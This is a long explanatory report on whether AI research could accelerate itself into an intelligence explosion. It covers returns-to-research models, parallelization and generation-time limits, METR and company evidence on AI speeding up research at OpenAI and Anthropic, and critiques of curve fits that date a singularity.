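The simple equation assumes that AI has taken over every part of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption and models AI research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, with AI able to do a growing share of them. Software progress then raises both efficiency, which is how much work each chip does on the tasks AI can handle, and capability, which is the share of tasks AI can handle.

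An explosion requires AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research output. Tadepalli assumes that one kind of task can replace another only to a limited degree. With the paper's figures, AI that could do half the tasks would multiply research output by at most 6, however many chips it had. If it could do four-fifths of them, the maximum would be about 60. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI work is spread over more tasks, leaving less for each.

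Each effect has its own returns ratio, and the outcome depends on the smaller one. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of research tasks to estimate a ratio of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew values from the uncertainty in each input.

In this model, people always do some research tasks, but progress can still accelerate without limit if the share of those tasks shrinks fast enough. Tasks that resist automation therefore seem a weaker objection to self-accelerating research than scarce chips. However, the capability estimate depends on METR's tasks resembling real research.

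The efficiency estimate matters more, because efficiency was the weaker of the two effects in 80% of simulations. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced an intelligence explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training, so the 49% is not the overall chance of an intelligence explosion.

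### Harder ideas and crowded research

In fields from agriculture to computer chips, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. AI developers have already used up some easy gains. They can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and they have found a much better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The exponent β is meant to account for this rising difficulty, but it is an average over past discoveries. If the remaining discoveries are harder than that average suggests, r could fall below 1 partway through an explosion.

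A second difficulty is that the equation doesn't seem to hold for very large changes in research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of at least two million expert researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as current models. They get this by dividing the roughly 10¹³ tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the number a model uses to do one day of a researcher's work. AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so research effort could rise a thousandfold almost at once. With λ = 1.40, the equation implies that progress would be about 16,000 times as fast by the next day. Chan and colleagues avoid this jump by starting their calculation at today's pace.

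In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell illustrates the limits of parallel work with a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps must wait for others. AI research has similar constraints. Many computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, and a million researchers would have to avoid repeating each other's work.

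Better tools, such as systems that coordinate teams of AI agents, raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. Trammell's answer therefore depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion takes longer. If they are slower still, AI raises the growth rate to a new, constant level. AI systems may be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their notes. This could bring a large one-time gain, but it wouldn't remove the limit on how many can usefully work at once. Hardly anyone has tried to measure how fast that limit rises.

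### How high could it go?

Chan and colleagues accept that any explosion must end, with r eventually falling below 1, because there is a best possible way to use a given amount of computing power. A forecast therefore depends on how far software is from that limit. With ε = 0.39, software that could improve only a hundredfold would bring progress to at most six times its starting speed, even if nothing slowed it before the limit. Room for a thousandfold improvement would raise that maximum to 15 times.

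Ord lists several reasons progress could level off. The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Some knowledge isn't in any training data, so an AI would have to do experiments in the world to get it. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't predict some chaotic systems. An intelligence explosion could therefore end well below the highest possible level, and two explosions that began with different technologies could end at different levels.

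### Why generation time matters

Improvement is continuous in the feedback equation, but AI companies improve their models in rounds. Ord compares this to a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The howl builds in steps of about a tenth of a second because the sound has to cross the gap each time. The corresponding delay for AI is the generation time, which is how long one full round of AI improving AI takes. It can be months for a new training run, or years for a new kind of chip.

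Ord proved exactly when such a process has a singularity. Let Aₙ be the system's ability after n rounds and Tₙ the time that round n takes. Ability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

- The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- Aₙ eventually passes every finite level.

The first condition allows infinitely many rounds to happen before some date, and the second ensures that they lead to unlimited ability. Very large improvements can't make up for rounds that are too slow. If round n takes 1/n as long as the first, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity. If it takes 1/n^1.01 as long, the total is finite, and even tiny, shrinking improvements can be enough. The date could still be distant. If the first round takes three months, all the rounds together take about 25 years.

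Any minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a fixed delay between developing an AI system and using it for research. Their equation still gives extremely fast growth when r is above 1. In the long run, the total number of doublings grows by a factor of r over each delay. With r = 1.39 and a three-month delay, that total would rise nearly fourfold every year but remain finite at every date.

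Large training runs can take three months or more. Developers can shorten a round of improvement, for example by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, and more efficient training would let them reach the same ability sooner. Some rounds are already very short, such as when an agent rewrites its own instructions and tools. Ord doubts that these short rounds could alone sustain an intelligence explosion, because such changes probably soon stop producing gains if the model itself stays the same. It also seems very unlikely that developers could cut the time for a complete round to nearly zero.

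In the path Ord considers more likely, people set the pace at first, and growth is roughly exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds of improvement get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, assuming that each round still improves the system by about the same factor. Later, as the system nears some ceiling, growth slows and levels off.

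Chan and colleagues' case shows how much a minimum time per round matters. Suppose every round doubles software quality, the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 24% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, infinitely many rounds fit into 19 months. If no round can take less than a month, the first six are unaffected, but every later round takes a month. After 19 months, software is about 500 times as good as at the start. Its quality keeps doubling every month until it approaches a ceiling, whose height nobody knows.

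## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The models of an intelligence explosion start from the point when AI does all the research. AI companies haven't reached that point, but their agents already write code and run experiments, and the companies have begun to publish figures on how much this helps. The figures measure different things. AI can do more of the work without researchers getting more done, if people spend the time they save checking the results. Researchers can get more done without AI models improving faster, if they are short of computing power or good ideas. AI models can also improve faster without AI's help if companies add chips or staff.

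Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. AI companies have since published much more evidence.

### How much of the work do AI agents do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest users more than $7,000.

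These numbers measure agents' running time, not their output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the 3.1 workdays into 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, summed across many agents running at once. Eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent solving the problem.

OpenAI also found that most of the agents' work in January was writing code. By August, agents were doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of experiments, and researchers were posting fewer requests for help in one of the company's main support channels. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what agents produced. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January at most levels of difficulty. However, in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

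The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company pointed out that its computing power had also grown significantly, so researchers might have run more experiments anyway. It also expected researchers to spend more and more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, so overall progress would grow much more slowly than agent use. OpenAI still concluded, based partly on its own staff's impressions, that agents were meaningfully speeding up its research.

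### How much more do researchers get done?

Developers can badly misjudge whether AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but thought it had made them faster. In a follow-up, developers worked an estimated 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it. METR (2026) thinks this estimate is probably too low, because some developers who expected AI to help them most stayed out of the study or withheld the tasks they thought it would speed up most. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Trials like this get harder to run as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it.

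Surveys avoid that problem but bring back the first one. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, the median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks that weren't worth doing before.

The mid-2026 evidence on Anthropic was mostly about code. In an essay, *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that it saw "early signs" of AI speeding up AI development, according to the software vendor Apolo. In July, METR (2026) estimated how an eightfold increase in code output would affect the total output of Anthropic's researchers. If they had spent half their time coding before AI, their total output would be 8^0.5 = 2.83 times what it was, under a standard economic formula. If AI mainly speeds up low-stakes code, the multiple falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. The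 eightfold figure may be too high, because AI often writes longer programs than a person would for the same purpose, and some of the extra code is barely useful. If half the code were unnecessary, the real increase would be fourfold and researchers would get twice as much done as before AI.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In an informal poll in April 2026, their answers averaged a fourfold gain in output, and by October the average was about twelvefold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. The gain may still have grown between the polls, provided staff haven't become more prone to exaggerate.

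One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they could try far more of them. That is a real gain, but experiments that are quick to set up may still have to wait for chips, and trying more of them doesn't guarantee that any will succeed.

### Why did Claude Mythos Preview score so high?

If better-equipped researchers produce better models, their models' scores should eventually rise faster. METR (2026) calls this a lagging measure, because it shows a speed-up only after a company has built the improvements into a model. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses internal as well as public benchmarks. Through Claude Opus 4.6, the scores of its best models rose at a fairly steady 13.6 points a year.

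In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, equal to about five months of progress at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only about one point above the line, within the normal error.

The jump may be due to size, since leaked information suggested that Mythos belonged to a new class of models larger than the Opus class. A larger model would bring a one-time gain without any speedup in the research itself, and later models of the old size would stay near the old trend line, as Opus 4.7 did. Anthropic attributed the jump to human efforts without giving details, which is consistent with a larger model or with a discovery about how to train one. The company may also have tuned its models more to its internal benchmarks than to public ones, which would exaggerate the jump.

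The other possibility is that AI was already helping Anthropic build better models. Opus 4.7's ordinary score is weak evidence against this, because the model came out only nine days after Mythos was announced. Anthropic's staff had probably used Mythos for some time before then, but there was still little time for that to improve Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also scored below Mythos, so it doesn't change the trend in Anthropic's best score.

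Curve-fitting couldn't settle the question in April. Anthropic fitted two lines to its scores and tried different dates for the bend between them. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Moving the bend by one model more than doubled the estimated speed-up because the series was short and Mythos was its last point.

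Later models made the size explanation less convincing. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old pace. But when METR added unreleased models, it found that growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, close to the lower of Anthropic's two April estimates. If the earlier rate was 15.5 points a year, that is about 29 points in a year, compared with about 21 from the old pace plus one jump of 5.8 points. Mythos may have been partly a one-off, but something else must explain most of the extra growth.

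### Are Anthropic's models really improving twice as fast?

METR had unusually close access when making its estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, staff numbers, AI use and training compute, but did not test the unreleased models themselves.

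The estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks were, the result ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9. Most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on the starting period. Anthropic's models improved rather slowly before late 2025, so part of the later growth may be catching up.

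Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons for the gap. METR's figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would make the company's recent growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Outsiders can't tell from the published evidence which explanation is right.

METR also relied on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. For example, it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the public can't see the supporting data. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable concern if the evidence shows how to train better models, but the redactions leave readers heavily dependent on METR's judgment.

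Anthropic's own estimates moved in the same direction. In the public version of its August Risk Report, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

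### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. It called this guess substantially uncertain, and thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the staff had no consensus.

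Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). If models improve at 1.9 times the old pace, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which gives about 1.7. The result changes a great deal with either input, as the table shows.

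| Overall pace compared with before | If AI causes half the extra speed | If AI causes 80% | If AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times, near the bottom of METR's range | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 times, using all developers' models | 1.2 | 1.32 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 times, METR's main benchmark estimate | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 3 times, near the top of METR's range | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |

Less than three months earlier, even the version of Lifland and colleagues' own model with the most aggressive assumptions gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November. The model could be wrong, METR's estimate could be too high, or both. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project had used, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

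A single reading is also weak evidence of how quickly the speed-up is growing. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that reached 1.7 in November, the model predicted very fast progress afterwards. It predicted slower progress when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because in most of the simulations that matched November alone, the speed-up had grown even faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months.

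One way to check the 1.7 figure is to ask how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress, which comes from better software and more training compute. If software normally provides half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If software normally provides two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast.

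Better software in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so making software progress three times as fast takes nine times as much research work. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times after several months. Cotra compares this gain to living ten days for every day that passes outside the company, which is far more useful than ten times as many colleagues.

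The staff polls gave 12, but Anthropic had estimated in the spring that doubling its progress would take about a 40-fold gain in researchers' output. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that engineering work is 1.6 times as fast, but that this makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Until someone measures how much chips limit research, researchers can't use a figure for their own productivity to confirm one for AI progress.

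### Can AI do original research?

All of this evidence concerns AI helping people. A research loop without people would also require AI to choose good questions and recognise good answers. In August 2026 the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor discussed a test of this ability called a shadow evaluation. An AI agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper, so it can't find the answer online, and the researchers who wrote the paper judge the result. In two such tests, the researchers rejected the agent's attempts.

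Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge harshly when someone else tries to answer their question. But newer models also fell short in November, both on Epoch AI's research tasks and when they designed evaluations for METR. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, however, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

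AI's record in mathematics is much stronger. In September, OpenAI released a proof about fluid flow, and hundreds of manuscripts followed in October. These results show that AI can solve research problems that people had not solved. Most of the skills involved, such as combining known methods and sustaining a long argument, also matter in AI research.

However, mathematics is unusually easy to check. Its problems are usually stated precisely, and a computer can verify a formal proof with little computation, so an AI system can fail thousands of times and keep the one attempt that works. Researchers trying to improve a language model rarely have such a test. A new training method might work on a small model but fail on a large one, and finding out takes time and chips. The gain may also be small enough to be due to chance.

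Software shows the same divide. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on software projects that take a person years or even decades, if the results were easy to check and few new ideas were needed. For AI to succeed 90% of the time, the projects would have to be much shorter, more like hours or days.

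Parts of AI research have quick checks. For example, an agent can measure whether a change makes a program run faster. If small training runs also predict the results of large ones, they could be used to test many new methods with little compute, and AI research would become more like mathematics in how quickly results can be checked.

### Has the loop closed?

People still direct the research at both companies. At OpenAI they set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to train a larger model. OpenAI said in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. METR said AI at Anthropic mainly helps people, although staff saw early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training.

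Feedback can begin while people are still involved in the research, and it probably has. If METR is right about Anthropic, models are helping researchers build better models, which then help them more. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this feedback can sustain itself only if each extra point on the capability index makes research at least 15% more productive. The staff polls allow a rough test. Between April and October, the average answer tripled from 4 to 12, while Anthropic's index rose by about 14 points at METR's estimated pace. That is a gain of about 8% per point, if the points are about the same size as Epoch's. People probably overstate their own gains, and research also depends on chips, so the true figure for research as a whole is likely to be lower. By this measure, AI is speeding up AI research, but not yet by enough for the acceleration to continue without more people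 and chips.

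## Can data show that a singularity is approaching, and when?

If AI research began to sustain its own acceleration, measured trends should eventually bend upward. Several people have tested for this by fitting a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and comparing it with slower-growing curves. This method doesn't require a threshold for superintelligence because the fitted curve gives the date, as it did in von Foerster's fit to world population.

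### Fitting hyperbolas to five series

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, tried this, half as a joke, on five measures of AI progress. They were scores on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), the number of tokens a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour in the previous twelve months. Pedersen fitted each one with

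y = k/(t_s − t) + c

where t_s is the date at which the curve becomes infinite, and k and c set its scale and height. Pedersen tried one t_s after another and recorded how well the best curve for each date matched the data.

For four of the five series, the fit kept improving as t_s moved later, up to the latest date searched. A hyperbola that becomes infinite centuries from now is almost straight over a few years, so a later date always fits a linear series better. Fitting all five series together also gives the latest date searched.

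Only the count of papers produced a best finite date, a Tuesday in 2034. Without that series, the date moved to the edge of the search range. Pedersen later corrected three wrong MMLU scores and got the same date to the millisecond, because those scores had never affected it.

Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them was accelerating. The data don't support the claim about machines, because most kinds of acceleration would not have shown up on the scales used. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. The series on AI-written code had only two points, and a hyperbola with any t_s can pass through both.

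Pedersen's test shows that a hyperbola fits the paper counts better than a straight line does, but so would almost any curve that bends upward. A quantity that doubles every year, with the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. Yet the best-fitting hyperbola for those five points reaches infinity about 1.6 years after the last one and explains 99.9% of the variation, compared with 87% for a straight line. Pedersen's method would therefore give a singularity date for any exponential series, and the number of papers on a fashionable subject may well grow exponentially.

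### Fitting raw values or logarithms

In 2025, after METR had measured GPT-5, a forum user fitted hyperbolas to METR's time horizons. The formula was H = A/(t_s − t)^q, where H is the horizon and q controls how the curve rises towards infinity. Each choice of q gave a different date:

| Exponent q | Date at which the horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
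| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The first three dates have passed, and the horizon is still finite. Each extra unit of q made the predicted date about six months later, so the date depended largely on the choice of exponent. Much larger values fit the data better, with improvement up to about q = 40, which at the same spacing would put the date in the mid-2040s. The forum user set large values aside because such exponents are usually close to 1 in physics, and because they expected AI to go from month-long tasks to tasks of any length within a few months.

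The better fit at large q suggested that an exponential might fit better still. As q grows and the date moves later with it, the hyperbola approaches an exponential, because (1 − x/q)^(−q) approaches e^x.

The forum user had nevertheless found that the hyperbola scored much better than the exponential. A reader who checked the code found that this was because it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the horizons.

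The difference matters because the horizons range from seconds to hours. If a curve is 20% too low for both a model with a two-hour horizon and one with a two-minute horizon, the errors are 24 minutes and 24 seconds. Squaring them gives the first 3,600 times the weight of the second. A fit to raw values therefore follows the newest models closely, and the old ones have almost no influence on it, while a fit to logarithms gives the two errors equal weight. Either method is reasonable, but the exponential had been fitted by one and judged by the other.

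The reader fitted both curves to the raw values, and the exponential fit better, with a total error of 0.107 against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. In a second run, the hyperbola's error was 0.209. When the reader fitted both curves to the logarithms, the exponential's advantage was larger, with an error of 1.3 against 6.9. The forum user accepted the correction.

This doesn't prove that growth is exponential. The reader also tried a double exponential, which implied much faster future growth, and an S-curve, which implied much slower growth, and both matched the data about as well as the exponential. But the exponential pattern isn't built into METR's method. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the points could have followed some other curve. The horizons were still rising exponentially when METR ended the series with Claude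 Mythos in May 2026.

### Which curves predict new data?

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each series and measured each curve's error over the next six months. It then added one more observation to the early part and repeated the test.

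Epoch AI did this for four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, predicted best across those three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On any one measure, several other upward-bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

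WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers haven't focused on in recent training. But only about a year of its results predates reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

This kind of acceleration is not evidence of a singularity. With a pair of straight lines, the pace changes once and is then constant again. On the logarithm of the horizon, a straight line means exponential growth, whereas a singularity would require the doubling time to keep shrinking to zero. For the hyperbola H = A/(t_s − t)^q, the doubling time at any moment, based on the current growth rate, is

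(ln 2)(t_s − t)/q

This is a straight line that falls to zero at t_s, so a chart of doubling times would be better for detecting a hyperbola than a chart of the horizons. On the doubling-time chart, an exponential would appear as a flat line, and Epoch's pair of lines would appear as a single drop.

METR's estimates of the doubling time have fallen from 196 days for 2019–2025 to 129 days for the period since 2023, and then to about 110 days. A single drop in 2024 could produce much the same numbers as a steady decline, because leaving out the slow early years shortens the estimate. The 110-day estimate is also harder to compare with the others because it uses new tasks.

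### How much do METR's data say about the date?

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes METR's results up to GPT-5.2. It jointly estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model, and tries four curves for how ability grows over time. All four fit about equally well. The table shows when each curve would bring the 50% time horizon to 125 years, the longest threshold the AI Futures Project has considered.

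| Growth of ability | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth in the horizon) | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| S-curve | Almost never | – |

The first three dates are within about two and a half years of one another, which is closer than one might expect for a threshold so far above current readings. The S-curve is more troubling because it fits the same data but rarely reaches the threshold. The four shapes still fitted about equally well when the analysis was repeated with the older results, which go back to 2019, although a researcher familiar with METR's method had said that some of them would probably fit the earlier years badly.

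The same reanalysis directly tests for a finite-time singularity. The test is Bayesian, so the analyst starts with a range of dates that seem plausible and uses the data to narrow it. METR's results hardly changed the range because they contained almost no information about when a singularity would occur. Any date would therefore have come from the analyst's starting assumptions.

METR (2026) sees a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. But it has little data on how sharply growth will depart from the exponential trend. An infinite horizon also need not mean unlimited ability, as Ord's argument about such measures shows.

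### Curves that predict a slowdown

S-curves fitted to the same kind of data can seem to show the opposite. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted one to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

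Ge and colleagues' comparison had the same flaw as the one made for the hyperbola. They fitted their S-curve to raw horizons, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for the exponential. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

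The simple S-curve failed almost at once. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling could hardly have been much above four and a half hours. In February 2026, the month the analysis came out, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and even the low end of the range for that estimate, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

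A second version is harder to dismiss. Ge and colleagues treated an AI model's horizon as the product of two abilities, a base ability and a gain from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. The base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and the gain from reasoning was due to reach its inflection point in June 2026. This version agrees with METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so the high readings of the spring don't count against it.

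They also proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can look exponential for a long time. Suppose five technologies each multiply the total and all start out growing at the same rate. The total then grows at five times that rate, and loses one-fifth of its original growth rate each time a technology levels off. Once the last one levels off, growth stops unless somebody invents a sixth. In this simplified case the growth rate can only fall, but the measured rate rose in 2024. Their fitted curve accounts for the rise by treating reasoning as a new technology that arrived late. Whether progress levels off then depends on whether another breakthrough of that size arrives, which can't be determined from METR's data.

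METR ended its old series before July, so nobody can check the prediction on exactly the same scale. The horizon on METR's new tasks has doubled about every 3.6 months, which is evidence against a plateau. OpenAI's internal horizon also kept growing from June to October, though more slowly than METR's trend.

### What a count of AI systems can show

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) counted well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and modeled the running total as a sum of S-curves, one for each wave of AI research. Each curve has a ceiling, a midpoint and a speed of growth. In their model, the third wave, deep learning, reaches its midpoint in 2024 and fades out between 2035 and 2040. A separate count of AI papers gave similar dates. They concluded that a singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future unless researchers made a fundamental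 breakthrough.

The main weakness is that the data count notable AI systems. A single system that could do all of AI research would add one to the total, the same as a minor game-playing program. In an intelligence explosion, the total might even grow more slowly if a few companies kept their best systems to themselves. The curve also implies less of a slowdown than the conclusion suggests, because the total roughly doubles between 2023 and 2040.

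The data ended in 2023, before the third wave's midpoint, so the estimated height of its ceiling depends on a slowdown that hadn't happened yet. Jin and colleagues also tested several other formulas. The runner-up was the log-periodic power law, the kind of curve that Johansen and Sornette used to date a singularity in 2052. On a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, the sum of S-curves got 168.6 for the full series and the log-periodic curve got 168.9. Lower is better, but a difference under 2 is usually treated as a tie. The S-curves did clearly better on average percentage error, with 3% against 15%, and on the systems that universities built. Still, on the standard score, the total count gives little basis for choosing between a curve that levels off and one designed to end in a singularity.

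### How long do trends last?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people often expect growth to level off too soon (a sigmoid is an S-curve). He accepts that every exponential must end. The airspeed record, for example, rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. But forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, and it kept going. United Nations projections also had falling birth rates levelling off too soon. Alexander's favourite example is the S-curve from Ge and colleagues, which the next AI model contradicted.

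The best way to predict when a trend will end, Alexander says, is to understand what drives it. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, so someone who knows the size of the population can estimate the peak. For those who don't understand what drives AI progress, or don't trust anyone who claims to, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it is T years old, the chance that it lasts at least s more years is

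T/(T + s)

Alexander dates the current trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. On that dating, it has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of ending within two years.

This is a good reply to anyone who says growth must level off and therefore will level off soon. It is much weaker as a forecast, because the result depends on when the trend began. If the trend began with the speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, it is two years and eight months old and has a 43% chance of ending within two years. The formula also gives a seven-year-old trend a 10% chance of lasting another 63 years. Even at the old pace of a doubling every seven months, the time horizon would double 108 more times in that period, which is hard to believe.

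Lindy's law doesn't help the case for a singularity either, because it concerns how long a trend keeps its present shape. An exponential that turns into a hyperbola has changed shape just as much as one that levels off.

### What if improvements arrive at random?

Li and colleagues examined whether, if AI research had become a self-accelerating loop, knowing the loop's exact strength would be enough to predict the date of a singularity. They used the feedback equation and Chan and colleagues' central values. In the original equation, software improves smoothly. Li and colleagues instead had it improve in separate steps that arrive at random, with the average wait getting shorter as the software gets better. They describe their figures as illustrations, not forecasts, and count the months from the point when AI does all the research.

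If each improvement doubles the quality of the software and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the average time to infinity is 19 months, the same as when every doubling arrives on schedule. But an unlucky run of slow improvements or a lucky run of fast ones can move the date a long way. The 5–95% range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. The range also depends on how big each improvement is:

| Effect of each improvement on quality | Mean time to infinity | 5–95% range | Chance within 12 months |
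|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | Practically zero |
| 10% better | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Twice as good | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

If progress consists of hundreds of small improvements, the slow and fast ones average out, but if it consists of a few large ones, the date depends mostly on how long the first two or three take. Nobody has measured which of these AI research resembles. Developers make many small changes to their training methods, but they also make occasional discoveries as important as the transformer. This randomness in timing doesn't affect whether the process explodes, which depends on whether the returns ratio r is above 1.

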